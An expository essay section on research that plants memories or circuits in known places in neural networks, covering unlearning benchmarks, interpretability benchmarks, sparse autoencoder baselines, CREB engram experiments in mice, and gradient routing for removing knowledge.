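In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted memories in individual weights and tested methods of "unlearning", which are supposed to remove information from a trained model. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, including details such as their email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the last two layers and a few other parts of the model. Text about a person could change only the weights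 of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

The unlearning methods had to erase the details of people in three groups and keep the details of people in the other three. Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much the method had changed it, or by whether the change reversed the original learning. They calculated the probability that a random weight from the right groups scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. This probability would be 0.5 for a method that changed weights indiscriminately.

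In the smaller model, SimNPO, which trains a model not to give the unwanted answers, had the best score of the ordinary methods for email addresses, 0.515. An "oracle" method that knew the right weights in advance scored 0.915, as expected, because it was allowed to change only those weights. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle did. Hase and Bansal had found a similar mismatch with editing.

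To see whether the information was still there, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models to answer questions about other invented people, then asked for each supposedly erased address up to 200 times. They recovered many addresses after using two methods that first choose which parts of the model to change, including AlphaEdit, which was developed from ROME. They recovered fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. Precise targeting therefore made erasure more durable in this case. But for phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

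The planted weights were unusually hard to find because they were scattered at random, whereas unlearning methods look for important layers or modules. Information that a model has learned normally might be easier to locate, so the low scores do not show that these methods would miss it. Even so, the results show that a method's success at suppressing a memory is no evidence that it found the memory.

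### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can plant a computation as well as a memory. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which head or MLP block carries out each step. But these weights are very different from those of a trained network, so a method that works on a Tracr model may fail on a trained one.

InterpBench, a collection of networks from 2024, is more realistic because its networks are trained to follow a chosen program. Suppose one step of the program checks whether a word has occurred before, and the designer wants a certain attention head to do this. During training, she replaces the head's activation with its value for another input, and trains the network to give the answer the program would give if the result of that step were replaced in the same way. She also replaces activations outside the chosen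 circuit and trains the network to ignore these changes. Otherwise, other parts could do the same job and the circuit would not be the only correct answer. Makou and colleagues trained their small transformers on two rules for a similar purpose, to check that their search could detect a real difference.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods across four tasks and five models. Most of the models are ordinary language models whose circuits are not known in advance, so the benchmark scores a circuit mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. It also includes an InterpBench network whose connections are known. Attribution methods such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep, were best at finding circuits. Entrants in a public competition later that year improved on these results, partly by combining several methods.

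A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model keeps an intermediate result, such as the digit it carries in a sum. The best method searches for a direction in activation space along which swapping values between two inputs changes the answer as expected. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method had an advantage because its search used examples of the intermediate result, while an autoencoder learns its features without them. Someone who doesn't yet know what a model computes could not use the best method this way.

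### Autoencoders against random directions

Sparse autoencoders also need a test with a known answer, because people can find a plausible meaning in almost any list of texts. In 2026, researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the patterns of activity were constrained to be random. The random versions did about as well on several measures. People or programs could interpret their features nearly as easily, small sets of their features worked nearly as well in probes, and changing the features had similar effects on the model's behaviour.

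Similar texts produce similar activations, so the texts whose activations lie furthest along a random direction will often have something in common. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a few are also likely to correspond closely to any property an experimenter has in mind.

The researchers also made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. Trained autoencoders could rebuild these activations well but fail to recover many of the true features. The earlier example of red triangles shows how this can happen. Good scores on the usual measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the network uses. But a particular feature can pass a stronger test, as the "Texas" features did in the Dallas example.

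### Choosing which neurons hold a memory

Experimenters can influence which of a mouse's neurons will take part in a memory before the mouse learns anything. They do this with CREB, a protein that switches on other genes and makes a neuron easier to excite. In 2007, Sheena Josselyn's laboratory in Toronto used a virus to raise CREB in a random minority of neurons in the lateral amygdala, then taught the mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. The neurons with extra CREB were much more likely than their neighbours to become active when the mice later recalled the fear. The total number of active neurons stayed about the same, which suggests that neurons compete to take part in a memory and only a limited number can.

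Two years later, the same laboratory killed the favoured neurons. Mouse cells normally resist diphtheria toxin, but the experimenters made the neurons with extra CREB vulnerable to it. After the mice had learned to fear the tone, an injection of toxin killed those neurons and the fear disappeared. It did not come back on its own, but the mice could learn to fear the tone again, so an inability to show fear cannot explain the loss. Killing a similar number of neurons without extra CREB left the memory intact, so general damage to the amygdala cannot explain it either.

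Unlike in ordinary engram tagging, the researchers knew which cells to test before the memory existed. Colón and colleagues list later work in which CREB had a similar role in the dentate gyrus. They also describe a type of dentate gyrus cell that is naturally easy to excite and more likely to join an engram, and inhibitory neurons that limit how many cells take part. But raising CREB only makes a neuron more likely to join the engram and does not guarantee it, and the experimenters did not choose which synapses would change.

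### Training knowledge into chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gained more control in artificial networks by deciding which parts could learn from each piece of training data. Let *a* be a layer's activation, and let stop(*a*) be the same number, except that the training algorithm treats it as fixed and sends no correction back through it. They replaced *a* with

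x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

x equals *a* for any value of m, so m does not affect the model's prediction. When m is 1, learning is normal, but when m is 0, no learning signal from the example passes back through x to the weights that produced *a*. An experimenter can set m to 1 for some neurons and 0 for others to confine what the model learns from a text to a chosen part of the model, and later delete that part.

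They used this method to remove knowledge of virology from a language model with 700 million parameters. In each of the first eight layers, they confined the learning of 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage was greater for biology only after the researchers had repaired the model with a little ordinary training. When they then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training it on two relevant texts, the error remained 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for ordinary text. The deleted neurons were therefore more important for virology, but the model had also come to rely on them for much else.

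The same method can separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to move around a grid of 25 squares, where it could end at a diamond or a ghost. They could see which it had reached in only some of the games. The program had two small sub-networks, one for each outcome, and in those games they let only the sub-network for the outcome reached learn. They could then send the program to diamonds by using the diamond sub-network alone. This worked about as well with information about 5% of the squares as other methods did with six times as much.

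Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. They divided the weights into a small set T for the target subject and a set R for everything else. If g is the gradient and η is the size of the learning step, the rules are:

| Training text | Change to T | Change to R |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the target subject | −ηg | None |
| Unlabelled | −ηg | −ηg |
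| Clearly about something else | None, with T set to zero while the model reads the text | −ηg |

After training, they set T to zero permanently. The step in the last row matters because it teaches the rest of the model to work without T. The change to the first row matters too, because the original method blocks corrections at the activations, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers and leaves some weights outside the chosen part free to learn. The new method calculates all the corrections as usual and then discards those for R.

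Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology from it. For the same performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles, but training to a given level of general performance took 6% more computation. Restoring the biology by further training took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method. Models trained without the biology articles took about as long, needing 85 or 92 million tokens depending on how strictly the researchers had filtered the data.

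### Leakage and damage

Gradient routing is more useful than filtering out unwanted texts only if it copes with unwanted texts that nobody has labelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine the Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, which they then disabled. When they left some Spanish stories unlabelled, this method removed more Spanish than filtering did, although the model's English was slightly worse. Less knowledge leaked from the unlabelled stories into the remaining weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards.

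Cloud and colleagues attribute this resistance to what they call *absorption*. Once the model has learned something about Spanish in T, those weights also help it predict unlabelled Spanish stories, so it makes fewer mistakes on them and there is less need to learn the same thing in R. In another experiment, they confined learning about the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

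Confining knowledge does not always make it easy to remove. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment in which repeated passages could change only "memorisation neurons" and other text could change only the remaining neurons. Even with all its neurons in place, the model performed worse than an ordinary one. The longer it trained, the more removing the memorisation neurons damaged its general predictions. The other neurons had presumably learned to work with signals from the memorisation neurons, much as HVC in the finch's brain depended on steady input from Nif. Shilov and colleagues switch T off for unrelated texts to try to prevent this.

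Planting data does not always reduce general ability either. Boglioni and colleagues also used masked gradients to plant personal data, and their models did about as well as before on most general tests. Their results may have been better because they started with trained models and let ordinary text change every weight. But this also means that the rest of the model could come to depend on the weights where the data was planted.

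### When nobody chooses the place

Gradient routing shows that a transformer can store much of its information about a subject in a small set of weights, but not that transformers do so without special training. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, and the lower layers that Eichin and colleagues found most involved in memorisation are also essential for ordinary language. The slow relearning in Shilov and colleagues' model isn't evidence of natural separation either, because their training rules created the separation.

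Absorption is more informative about ordinary training, because the unlabelled texts could change any weight. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual models, unlabelled Spanish stories still changed mainly the weights that already dealt with Spanish. An ordinary model might concentrate related knowledge in the same way, starting from small accidental differences early in training. If so, the location could vary between training runs. To test this, researchers would have to remove the masks partway through training and see whether new knowledge of the subject still went to the same weights.

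The CREB experiments are better evidence about natural memory than gradient masking is about ordinary language models, which are trained with nothing like a mask on their gradients. Neurons naturally differ in excitability and seem to compete to store a memory, and raising CREB biases that competition. However, the extra CREB may have concentrated the memory in fewer or more dominant neurons than usual, so a fear memory that formed naturally might be harder to erase.
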